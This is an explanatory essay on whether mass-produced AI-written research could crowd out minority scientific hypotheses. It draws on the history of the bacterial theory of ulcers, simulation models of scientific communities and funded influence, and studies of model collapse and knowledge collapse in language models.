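# Could AI-generated research crowd out minority hypotheses in science?

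## What crowding out a hypothesis means, and why it matters

A hypothesis is crowded out when it loses standing because the volume of other work has grown, rather than because of evidence against it. Fewer researchers propose it, publish it, read about it, mention it in summaries or win funding to test it, although nobody has shown it to be wrong. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise, search and carry out research tasks, have made this a practical concern. People can now use them to produce a research paper, peer review or literature survey with very little effort, but the time experts have for reading has not grown to match.

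A minority hypothesis is an explanation that only a small share of a field's researchers take seriously, whether or not it is true. Because these hypotheses have few supporters, they have the least attention to lose. Consensus is the position that most specialists treat as settled enough to teach and to build on without arguing for it again. Framing, which is harder to see, is the way a field sets up a question, including which causes researchers consider and which outcomes they measure. For example, doctors who ask how best to lower a patient's stomach acid have already framed stomach ulcers as an acid problem, which leaves out a bacterial cause. Changing the framing appeals to sponsors who can pay for a great deal of research, partly because it can be done without anyone publishing a false sentence.

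### Why a field keeps unlikely ideas under test

John Stuart Mill's classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859) is that an opinion society silences may be wholly or partly true. Even a false one is useful, because people who never have to defend the accepted view forget the grounds for it. The philosopher Helen Longino extended the argument to science in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). On her account, background assumptions determine what scientists count as evidence for a hypothesis, and scientists seldom notice their own assumptions, though colleagues with different ones do. Objectivity is therefore a property of communities, and it depends on having places to publish criticism and on the community changing its mind in response. A large volume of papers threatens mainly the second condition, because critics can still publish but are less likely to get an answer.

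Minority hypotheses also matter for an economic reason. If a hundred laboratories already work on the favoured explanation, another adds little, while the first to test a rival may add a lot. Still, a field need not test every hypothesis. Most minority hypotheses are probably wrong, testing costs money, and it is difficult to decide which dissent deserves protection.

### The ulcer story, and what historians dispute in it

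The standard example of a true hypothesis that a field neglected is that bacteria can cause peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum just below it. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises the usual account. Until 1954 researchers pursued both stomach acid and bacteria as explanations, without settling on either. Then the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. His method was poor at detecting spiral bacteria, but his result supposedly turned the field away from the bacterial hypothesis for some thirty years, until the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* and linked it to ulcers.

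Popular versions of the story add a closed-minded establishment. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, describes a medical elite that was wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Marshall did drink a culture of the bacterium, but he developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which cleared up without becoming an ulcer. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

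Both halves of this story are now in doubt. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. Palmer's study could hardly have ended a line of research that so few people were pursuing. The sample is mostly American and begins in 1943, so it cannot show when the bacterial hypothesis lost support, but Radomski and colleagues list several plausible reasons why it did. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others failed to reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers. Ulcers had also spread among soldiers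 during the war, which made stress a popular explanation.

The second half concerns the 1980s. Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) records that the Australian gastroenterologists' society did turn down Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, while accepting 59 of 67 submissions. But *The Lancet* published the full study the next year, and bacteriologists soon accepted that the organism lived in the stomach. Gastroenterologists took longer to accept that it caused ulcers, and they had reasons for doubt. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* points out that acid treatment healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo, though the ulcers typically came back once treatment stopped. Trials eventually settled the matter. In one that Marshall and Warren helped to run from 1985, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still carried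 the bacterium and in 21% of those who had got rid of it. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. The ten-year delay was long for patients, but researchers spent a good part of it collecting the evidence that the doubters lacked.

The most famous case is therefore weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests. The bacterial hypothesis was indeed neglected before 1954, perhaps without good reason, since Šešelja and Straßer have argued that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Yet failed replications are evidence against a hypothesis, and so, more weakly, is the success of a rival treatment. The case shows that a true explanation can almost vanish from a literature, but not that the sheer quantity of work on acid was the cause.

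### Five places where a hypothesis can drop out

The ulcer story is more useful for showing where minority hypotheses can be lost. A high volume of research can crowd them out at five stages, and a remedy for one stage may not help at another.

1. Nobody proposes the hypothesis. Researchers work on the questions their colleagues are working on, or they take suggestions from a tool that offers everyone much the same ones.
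2. Reviewers do not accept it. A reviewer with too many manuscripts has little time for an unfamiliar argument, and fit with existing belief is a quick test to apply. Marshall's conference report fell here, whatever the reason.
3. It appears in print, but few people read or cite it. In 1940 two researchers, Freedberg and Barron, reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients. Their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.
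4. Syntheses leave it out. A synthesis is any text that condenses many studies, such as a review article or an AI-written literature report. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell set out a "Theory of Multiple Etiology" for ulcers, with personality, emotional strain and heredity among the causes. Bacteria did not appear.
5. Nobody funds it. John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 and in 1967 asked the health ministry for a trial on 100 patients. Science-Based Medicine recounts that the authorities refused, and that drug companies were not interested either. Lykoudis had never identified a bacterium, which made the refusal easier to defend.

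The last stage feeds back into the first, because researchers tend to propose what they expect somebody to pay for.

### Share, amount and refutation

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 10 of them on a minority hypothesis. Some years later it publishes 1,000, of which 20 are on that hypothesis. The hypothesis's share has fallen from 10% to 2%, although the number of papers on it has doubled. Whether it has lost attention depends on how researchers choose what to read. If the field has 200 researchers who each read 50 papers a year, chosen at random, readings of papers on the hypothesis fall from 1,000 a year to 200, because reading time stayed fixed while the field's output grew. If researchers instead search by topic and read whatever they find, the other 980 papers may do the hypothesis no harm. A falling share is therefore a warning sign, but establishing a loss requires evidence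 of a decline in readings, citations, grants or researchers working on the hypothesis.

A hypothesis can follow the same curves when it is rejected on the evidence. The view that acid alone explains most ulcers rightly lost both share and absolute support after the antibiotic trials. A hypothesis has been crowded out if it would have kept its standing with the same evidence but less competing work. Researchers can't rerun history to check this, so they have to use indirect methods such as models, experiments and comparisons between fields.

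### How citations steer attention

Researchers find much of what they read by following references from papers they already know. Search engines often favour heavily cited papers, and hiring and grant committees count citations. Papers that have already been cited therefore tend to attract more attention. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the same pattern among scientists, with recognised scientists receiving more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew.

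Suppose two papers have equal merit, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has, plus one. Each paper is equally likely to get the first citation, but whichever gets it is then twice as likely as the other to get the second. Over many citations, the split between the papers can settle almost anywhere, purely by chance. In a real field, this kind of reinforcement helps to form a canon, the small set of most-cited papers that everyone treats as the common reference, and a minority hypothesis usually starts outside it.

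Three measures describe how concentrated citations are. The top share is the percentage of citations that goes to the most-cited papers, such as the top tenth. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in citations between two randomly chosen papers, divided by twice the mean number of citations per paper. It is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper has all the citations. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of citations, so large shares dominate it. In each row below, the papers have 100 citations in total.

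| Papers | Share of top tenth | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten papers with 10 citations each | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| One paper with 55 citations, nine with 5 each | 55% | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| The same ten, plus ninety that nobody cites | 100% | 0.945 | 0.325 |

The third row adds ninety uncited papers to the second and leaves every other paper's citations unchanged. This more than doubles the Gini coefficient and raises the top share to its maximum, but the Herfindahl index stays the same. Researchers therefore need to decide how to treat uncited papers before they can measure whether mass-produced papers concentrate attention.

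All three measures also count papers rather than hypotheses. If the paper with 55 citations defends the minority view, concentration helps that view. Citation counts don't distinguish approval from dispute either. Palmer cited Freedberg and Barron, who had warned that staining methods like his were unsuitable, and his citation added to their total just as an endorsement would have.

### The worry and the opposite hope

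The best-known statement of the worry about AI is Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They argue that when one way of doing research is cheaper or more prestigious than the others, it spreads, and the questions it can answer come to dominate. As online studies became popular in social science, for example, questionnaires in which people describe themselves, which are easy to put online, became more common than measures of actual behaviour. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to have this effect on a much larger scale. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests.

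They distinguish two kinds of monoculture. In "monocultures of knowing", one approach to asking questions and deciding when an answer is good enough displaces the rest. With AI, they expect the dominant approach to be quantitative and geared to prediction. In a "monoculture of knowers", tools that reflect the outlook of their developers and training data replace people with varied backgrounds. The first kind creates an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Scientists who don't know their field has narrowed have no reason to correct it, and a steady supply of new findings makes the narrowing harder to notice.

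This is a forecast, which Messeri and Crockett support with precedents and with psychological research on how people overrate their own understanding. It also differs somewhat from crowding out by volume. In their account, researchers favor hypotheses that suit the tools, so an unpopular idea might gain if a machine can test it easily, while a popular one that rests on fieldwork might lose. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West come closer to the question of volume in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate among four groups of scientists. They warn that one or a few widely used LLMs may keep suggesting similar hypotheses to everyone, and that careless or malicious authors can produce papers in bulk at almost no cost.

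Others expect the reverse. In the same debate, Eric Schulz and colleagues liken an LLM to a knowledgeable research assistant, fallible but capable of very good work. Such help is most useful to people who have no assistants. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) describes the wider hope that AI will "democratize" science by giving small teams abilities that used to require rare expertise and expensive equipment, and that it will identify promising directions a field has neglected. In the paper's simulations, a tool that gave every team the same advice helped only under narrow conditions and otherwise did harm, while advice fitted to each team's situation could preserve diversity and helped more widely.

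Lykoudis's case is a fair test of the hope that LLMs will help researchers with minority hypotheses. An LLM could have found him the 1940 report of spiral bacteria and helped him write the manuscript that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected in 1966. But it could not have grown the bacterium or given him a hospital ward for his trial. The far larger number of researchers studying stomach acid would also have had the same tool.

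## Mathematical models of how communities abandon ideas too early

Since about 1990, philosophers of science have used models to study how a community can drop a good idea even though all its members reason sensibly. In a simulation, unlike in history, researchers can run the same community thousands of times and change one thing, such as how widely laboratories share their results.

### Dividing scientists between rival ideas

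Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) set out the basic problem that scientists who all follow the best evidence may end up working on the same theory. In a passage quoted in the essay *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, Kitcher imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on April 23, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. If chemists also work only on the theory they believe, nobody is left to develop phlogiston, even though it is almost as likely to be right as Lavoisier's theory.

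Kitcher separated what scientists should believe from what they should work on. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose ten chemists face two theories, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%. If n chemists work on the right theory, they solve the problem with probability n/(n + 2), so each extra chemist raises the chance of success by less than the one before. If all ten work on the favourite, the community's chance of success is 0.7 × 10/12, or 58%. If six work on the favourite and four on the rival, it is 0.7 × 6/8 + 0.3 × 4/6, or 72.5%, the highest chance any split can give.

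If the chemists care only about winning the prize for the solution, and everyone in the successful group is equally likely to win it, each has a 5.8% chance when all ten work on the favourite. A chemist who moves to the rival theory alone has a 10% chance, and so gains by moving. Once two have moved, nobody else would gain by joining them, and the community's chance of success is 71%. Competition for the prize therefore produces most of the improvement that a planner could achieve by assigning chemists to theories.

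In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) writes that Kitcher's paper left philosophers asking how best to divide research effort and how a community can reach that division. Viola argues that reaching it depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. In the illustration, a university that paid its chemists for each paper, regardless of who solved the problem, would remove their reason to move to the rival approach.

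### How shared results can end the testing

Kitcher's chemists know the odds, but Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) adopts a model by two economists in which scientists have to learn them by experiment. The model is a "two-armed bandit" problem, named after a slot machine with two levers. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) labels the levers A, for "All Right", and B, for "Better". The scientists all know that method A succeeds half the time, but they are unsure whether the new method, B, succeeds slightly more often (0.5 + ε) or slightly less often (0.5 − ε). B is in fact the better method, so it can stand for a minority hypothesis that happens to be true.

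The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Each lab starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better method.
2. Labs with a belief above 0.5 use B, and the others use A.
3. Each lab tries its chosen method a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
4. Each lab looks at its own results and those of the labs it is linked to, and updates its belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
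5. The rounds continue until every lab uses A, or until all are nearly certain that B is better.

To update its belief, a lab multiplies its odds that B is better by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), raised to the power of successes minus failures. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a lab gives B a 60% chance of being better, or odds of 1.5. After three successes and seven failures, it multiplies those odds by (0.55/0.45)⁻⁴, or about 0.45. Its belief that B is better drops to 40%, so it uses A in the next round.

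From then on the lab produces no evidence about B. A lab that is too optimistic about B will discover its mistake because it keeps testing. But a lab that is too pessimistic stops testing, so it can learn of its mistake only from a neighbour that is still testing B, and never will if every lab stops.

Faster sharing makes this more likely. When every lab sees every result, one unlucky run can turn the whole community against B in a single round. If the labs form a ring, each sees only its own results and those of two neighbours. Each lab then has less data and makes more mistakes, but the mistakes differ between labs, so at least one lab usually keeps testing B, and its results can persuade its neighbours to try B again. Zollman found that communities with fewer links were slower to agree but more often right.

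Disagreement is useful only if it is temporary, and philosophers call this transient diversity. In a later version of the model, Zollman got the same protection by giving the labs more extreme starting beliefs, which took more evidence to change. Communities that were both stubborn and poorly informed failed to agree on the truth.

### How narrow the conditions are

In Zollman's model, the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time and its rival 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) tested larger differences. They also varied the number of trials and labs, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times. With ten labs each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

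Larger communities also gained less from limited sharing. With 100 labs and B back at 50.1%, the fully linked community reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked community. Smaller samples increased the ring's advantage. Limited sharing therefore helps where a few labs run small studies of methods that are hard to tell apart. Some specialised fields may fit that description, but large fields with clear results do not.

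Even for the difficult cases, Rosenstock and colleagues see better solutions than telling scientists less. Labs can keep exploring a method that looks slightly worse, or a field can demand more data before it drops one. They don't dismiss the effect, though. It never reversed in their simulations, and they cite two experiments with some evidence for something similar. In one, people searching for high payoffs seemed to do better in less connected groups when the search was hard.

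Rosenstock and colleagues describe Zollman's model as a "how-potentially" story, which identifies something that might happen in a real community and deserves investigation. The model cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows which settings match which field. A result that persists across many changes to the model is more likely to be true of real communities, and Šešelja likewise recommends comparing whole classes of models. By that standard, the need for transient diversity is better supported than the benefit of sharing less, because Rosenstock and colleagues found that need in every model they discussed.

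Their results also count against the simple worry that a greater volume of research, by itself, crowds out minority hypotheses. More labs and larger samples made the simulated communities more reliable, so a large amount of genuinely new data should protect a true minority hypothesis. But each result in these simulations comes from a separate set of trials, which is not always true of results in published papers.

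### One unlucky result, reported five times

The figures in this example are invented. The known method succeeds 50% of the time, and the minority method's true success rate is 55%. As in the later version of Zollman's model, a lab's belief about the minority method is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). The values a and b act like counts of past successes and failures, and the lab estimates the success rate as a/(a + b).

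The lab starts from Beta(4,3), which gives the minority method an estimated success rate of 4/7, or 0.57, so it tries the method. It sees 3 successes in 10 trials. The tallies become 7 and 10, the estimate falls to 7/17, or 0.41, and the lab stops. Four or fewer successes would have stopped it, and a method with a 55% success rate produces such a result about 26% of the time.

The estimate would return to 0.5 after about 30 more trials at the true rate. On average, those trials would produce 16.5 successes and 13.5 failures, raising both tallies to 23.5. Another lab would have to run them, because this one has abandoned the idea.

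Now suppose that five papers report the same ten trials, and the lab treats the papers as independent. It adds 15 successes and 35 failures to its starting tallies. Its estimate becomes 19/57, or 0.33, and the lab would need about 190 further trials to bring it back to 0.5. Each extra copy adds 40 trials to that number, although it contains no new evidence.

Copies of a lucky result would also mislead the lab, but the lab would keep testing the method, and the new trials would gradually correct its estimate. Unlucky results do the lasting damage because they can lead people to abandon a method before further trials correct the estimate. An established method is not at risk because its success rate is already known.

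A careful reader would count the ten trials once. That is easy if all five papers cite the same experiment, but much harder if they describe it in different words or leave out where the data came from. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model with the same problem, in which readers could receive one result twice, once from the scientist and once from somebody with an interest in spreading it. When the modellers removed the double counting, readers were harder to mislead, particularly those who followed many scientists. But the general pattern stayed the same, so double counting was only part of the problem.

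### Funded influence without fraud

Weatherall and colleagues built that model to study how the tobacco industry cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They kept Zollman's labs and added two kinds of participant who run no experiments. Policy makers start out doubtful about method B and learn from some of the labs. A propagandist, who wants them to keep preferring A, watches all the labs and passes on every result that happens to favour A, which the modellers call selective sharing. All the results are genuine, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

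In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Weatherall and colleagues compare the process to a tug of war. In each round, the average effect on a policy maker's belief is

new belief = Y_P × Y_S × old belief,

where Y_S stands for the pull of the scientists' results and is always greater than 1, and Y_P stands for the pull of the propagandist's selection and is always less than 1. If the product is below 1, more rounds of debate make matters worse. A long scientific argument, which can protect a community of labs from settling too early, then gives the propagandist more material.

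A larger literature gives the propagandist more misleading results to share, a problem Zollman's labs did not face. Suppose again that B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials. About 26% of studies will have more failures than successes. The propagandist then has about five such results to share each round if 20 labs are testing B, and about 26 if 100 labs are. A policy maker with time to follow ten labs still hears from only ten. Weatherall and colleagues found that adding labs often left policy makers worse informed for this reason, even though the extra research was honest and most of it supported the correct conclusion.

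Larger studies leave the propagandist far fewer misleading results to use. With 100 trials per study, about 13% would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand would. The same arithmetic applies to propagandists who pay for their own research and publish only what suits them. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B. But if they run 1,000 studies of one trial each, about 450 will fail, and publishing only those makes it look as if B never works. Writing up so many tiny studies takes work, which LLMs reduce.

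Paying for research was often less effective than selectively sharing existing results, because a large field working on a hard problem produces many misleading results on its own, and passing them on costs little. Well-meant selection can also do harm. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers reached the truth more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. Equal coverage is a poor way to protect minority hypotheses in general, because it helps them whether or not the evidence supports them.

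A sponsor can also influence the scientists. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) showed how this could happen without money changing any scientist's mind. Their motivating example was drugs for irregular heartbeat. Researchers often judged these drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, but the drugs turned out to raise the death rate. In the simulations, patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. Twenty scientists study the question with different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. The scientists believe in their methods and keep them whether or not anyone pays.

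The company gives money to scientists whose methods already favor the drug. The money pays for extra trials, so colleagues see more results from these scientists. The extra trials also affect what newcomers learn. When somebody leaves the field, the replacement learns a method from one of the remaining scientists, with a probability proportional to the number of trials each scientist runs. Suppose four of 20 scientists use a method that favors the drug and everyone runs 75 trials a round. A newcomer then has a 20% chance of learning such a method. If the company pays each of the four to run another 100 trials, the chance rises to 37%.

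In Holman and Bruner's model, even small company grants made the community less likely to reach the right conclusion, and larger grants had a stronger effect. The grants have this effect only if scientists differ at the start, because a company cannot select among scientists who all do the same thing. A public agency that funded the most productive scientists made the bias worse, because company money had helped make them productive. An agency that ignored company-funded trials when it assessed applicants did much better.

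One objection to this model is that the company knows in advance how each scientist's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, replaced it with a company that has to learn from results whom to fund. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds, the company still prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth in many runs, and it did so more easily when their methods varied more. A second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. So the result does not depend on the company knowing the outcomes in advance, although both models assume that funding turns directly into more research.

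It is less clear whether AI-written papers fit that assumption. The company's money pays for real trials, while extra text alone would add no evidence. But hiring committees and prospective students often judge scientists by how much they publish. If a sponsor's favoured scientists could publish twice as much with the same data, they might still train more of the next generation.

### When every team asks the same AI

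None of these models includes an AI system. In an August 2026 study, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated research teams that can ask an AI system for advice. They used an NK landscape, a standard model of problems whose parts affect one another. A team's research strategy is a list of N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain screening program or a certain test animal. Each decision contributes to the strategy's score by an amount that also depends on K of the other decisions. The score is the average of the N contributions.

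When K is 0, a team can improve each decision separately. When K is higher, a team that works this way can miss the best combination. Suppose a project with two decisions scores 0.6 with the old program and the old animal, 0.4 or 0.5 if the team changes only one of them, and 1.0 if it changes both. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6.

The main simulations have 100 teams, 20 decisions and K = 9. Ten of the decisions are computational, and the AI can advise only on those. Each team also has a speciality, usually ten randomly chosen decisions that it can explore without help. In every round, a team looks at the strategy of its most successful neighbour, asks the AI, or tries changing one decision in its speciality. It adopts what it finds only if its own score improves, and otherwise it gains nothing that round.

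The most important factor is decomposability, the extent to which the computational decisions and the rest form separate problems. Fazelpour and colleagues measure it as the share of dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem. With K = 9, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. A decomposability of 0.8 means that on average eight of the ten are in the same half, and at 1 the two halves are independent. Fazelpour and colleagues tested three kinds of advice and compared each with the same community without AI.

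| Advice | What the AI recommends | Halves closely linked | Halves fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational half of the best-performing team's strategy | Little or no lasting benefit, and harm with heavy use | Gains, mostly with light to moderate use |
| Randomised | The computational half of a strategy picked at random from the top tenth of teams | From no benefit to harm as use rises | Gains that last under heavy use |
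| Personalised | The one computational change that would most improve the asking team's score | Substantial gains | Gains, but slightly smaller than with randomised advice |

Uniform advice gave reliable gains only when decomposability was 0.8 or more. It reduced diversity, measured by how many decisions the teams made differently during a run, by 25% on average. That loss was not always harmful, because teams often converged on something better when the halves were separate. When the halves were closely linked, the best team's computational choices were often wrong for a team that had made other choices elsewhere. That team rejected the advice but lost a round in which it could have explored.

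The harm would be hard to notice because the gains come first. Uniform advice raised scores early in the run in every case that Fazelpour and colleagues report. Teams with narrow specialities of five decisions kept a small benefit to the end. For the teams with the most expertise, which could explore 15 decisions by themselves, the early gains often turned into losses because the community had settled on a good strategy before anyone found a better one.

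Randomising the advice did not solve this for closely linked problems, because it only changed which unsuitable advice a team received. Personalising the advice solved it, and with light use kept diversity at its usual level or slightly above. To check why, Fazelpour and colleagues tried a tool that copied another team's whole computational half, as the uniform tool did, but picked the half that would work best for the team asking. It clearly outperformed uniform advice, so the benefit came from fitting the advice to the team.

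Personalised advice worked less well when the halves were fully separate. The tool evaluated only one change ahead, which can lead a team to a nearby dead end. A version that could recommend two changes at once did better. Teams also got better results when they spent more of their own effort on the decisions the AI could not help with.

Unlike any real tool, the personalised tool has complete information about a team's strategy and exactly how each change would affect the score. When Fazelpour and colleagues made it err some of the time, it did slightly worse but the pattern held. The teams are idealised too, because they recognise bad advice at once and have no prior beliefs for a personalised tool to affirm. Experiments on real systems are needed to measure how varied their advice is and how far it follows the user.

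The simulation also does not model papers, so it can show which approaches teams try but not which findings people read. It assumes that every team can use the same tool equally often. Fazelpour and colleagues leave to later work the case where only some groups have access. That case matters most if well-funded groups can buy more AI research than their rivals.

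## Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Zollman's simulated laboratories lost a good method because they stopped testing it. A view can also disappear through copying, without anyone judging it. Suppose 1% of a field's papers defend a minority hypothesis, and an author summarises 100 papers picked at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being a paper that doesn't defend the hypothesis, so the author misses it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With only 20 papers, the probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the next author works from the summary instead of the papers, they cannot recover a hypothesis that the summary left out.

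Language models raise this problem in two forms, either of which can occur without the other. Model collapse is the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on text written by earlier models. Knowledge collapse happens in people, whose knowledge narrows when they rely on AI answers that favour common views.

### How repeated copying loses rare content

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast items disappear in the harshest case, where each round draws its items at random from the previous round and then discards the old ones. Items that start with more copies tend to last longer. By their formula, a view with one paper out of 100 has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A view with ten papers out of 1,000 has the same 1% share but about an 82% chance, and one with 100 papers out of 10,000 is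 almost certain to survive. A growing field therefore protects a minority hypothesis from this kind of loss, as long as the number of papers on it grows in proportion and people also read more, which is the harder condition to meet.

Random copying has no bias against minority views. If the rounds go on forever, one view ends up with everything, and a view that starts with 1% has a 1% chance of being that view. Language models add a bias. Common methods of generating text pick the most likely continuations, so, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes, even a model that had learned its training data perfectly would over-produce common content. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that in one open model's training data, the number of different two-word sequences was 71% of the total number. The figure was 32% in text the model wrote by always taking the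 most likely next word, and 57% when it drew words at random from its own probabilities. The diversity of word sequences is only a rough guide to the diversity of ideas.

Quantities modeled with a bell curve, such as estimates of a drug's effect, show the same loss. Each round draws n values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (the standard method, which picks the curve that makes the data most probable). The values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so each new curve keeps on average only a fraction (1 − 1/n) of the previous variance. With n = 100, the average loss is 1% per round, which leaves 37% of the variance after 100 rounds. Extreme values become rare much faster. About one value in 370 on the original curve lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. On a curve with 37% of the variance,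 only about one in 1.4 million lies beyond that same distance.

Statisticians can correct the estimate so that the average variance stays constant, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in every run still shrinks to zero. The same thing happens with an investment that gains or loses 50% with equal probability. Its average value never changes, but one gain and one loss leave 75% of the money, so nearly every investor is eventually ruined. The variance takes roughly as many rounds to vanish as there are samples in each round. Real training data has a very large number of samples, so Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time, at least in distributions this simple.

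### The demonstration and the reply

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from them. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 when later generations were trained on none of the original text, but performance fell only slightly when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of it.

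In one of the worst outputs, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues call this stage late collapse, when the output has little to do with the original data. In early collapse, which matters more for minority hypotheses, the model still writes sensibly but has begun to lose rare content. Their method probably sped up the loss, because the models generated text by searching for likely continuations instead of sampling at random.

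An early version of the *Nature* paper had circulated since 2023, and a reply appeared a few months before the paper was published. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the internet adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, and the models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's. When they kept all the earlier stories, the error stayed level or fell.

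For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the difference exactly. If c is the error of the first model, then after n rounds

- with old data replaced, the error is c × n;
- with old data kept, the error is c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After ten rounds, the first error is 10c and the second is about 1.55c. The second never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times c. In the second case, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data by round i, so its random noise moves the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

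A bound on average error does not guarantee that a model keeps rare content, because the model can lose everything said by 1% of sources and still do well on average. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, models trained on a growing set of face pictures kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

Original papers can also become harder to find even if they are all kept. Suppose one of 100 original papers covers a minority hypothesis, and nine batches of 100 machine-written papers are then added, none of which mention it. The original is now one paper in 1,000. An author who picks 100 times at random, with repeats allowed, has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰), up from 37% before the additions.

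### Which condition holds in practice

Commercial training lies between the two extremes because developers keep old data but collect new data containing a growing amount of machine-written text. Later research has mostly agreed about the extremes and turned to what happens between them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that full replacement destroys variety however capable the model is. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulated data prevented complete collapse. It then sets a stricter test, based on the chance that a model's coverage of some rare content falls below a set fraction of its earlier level. This test comes closer to measuring whether a minority hypothesis would survive.

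The number of different models matters too. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, they pooled everything the models wrote and divided it again as training data for the next round. A single model did best at first because it had the most data to learn from, but four models had the best average performance over all ten rounds. Adding 10% real text in each round helped, though less than having several models did. Larger models made the decline of a single-model system worse. This is concerning because the models tested had at most about 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and Hodel and West think that leading commercial models have trillions.

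Newer models have not shown the predicted decline, at least in the range of their claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared models released between late 2022 and 2025 and found that the newer ones generally produced more varied claims about the world. The newer models' training data probably contained more machine-written text, so other changes seem to have outweighed any harm it did.

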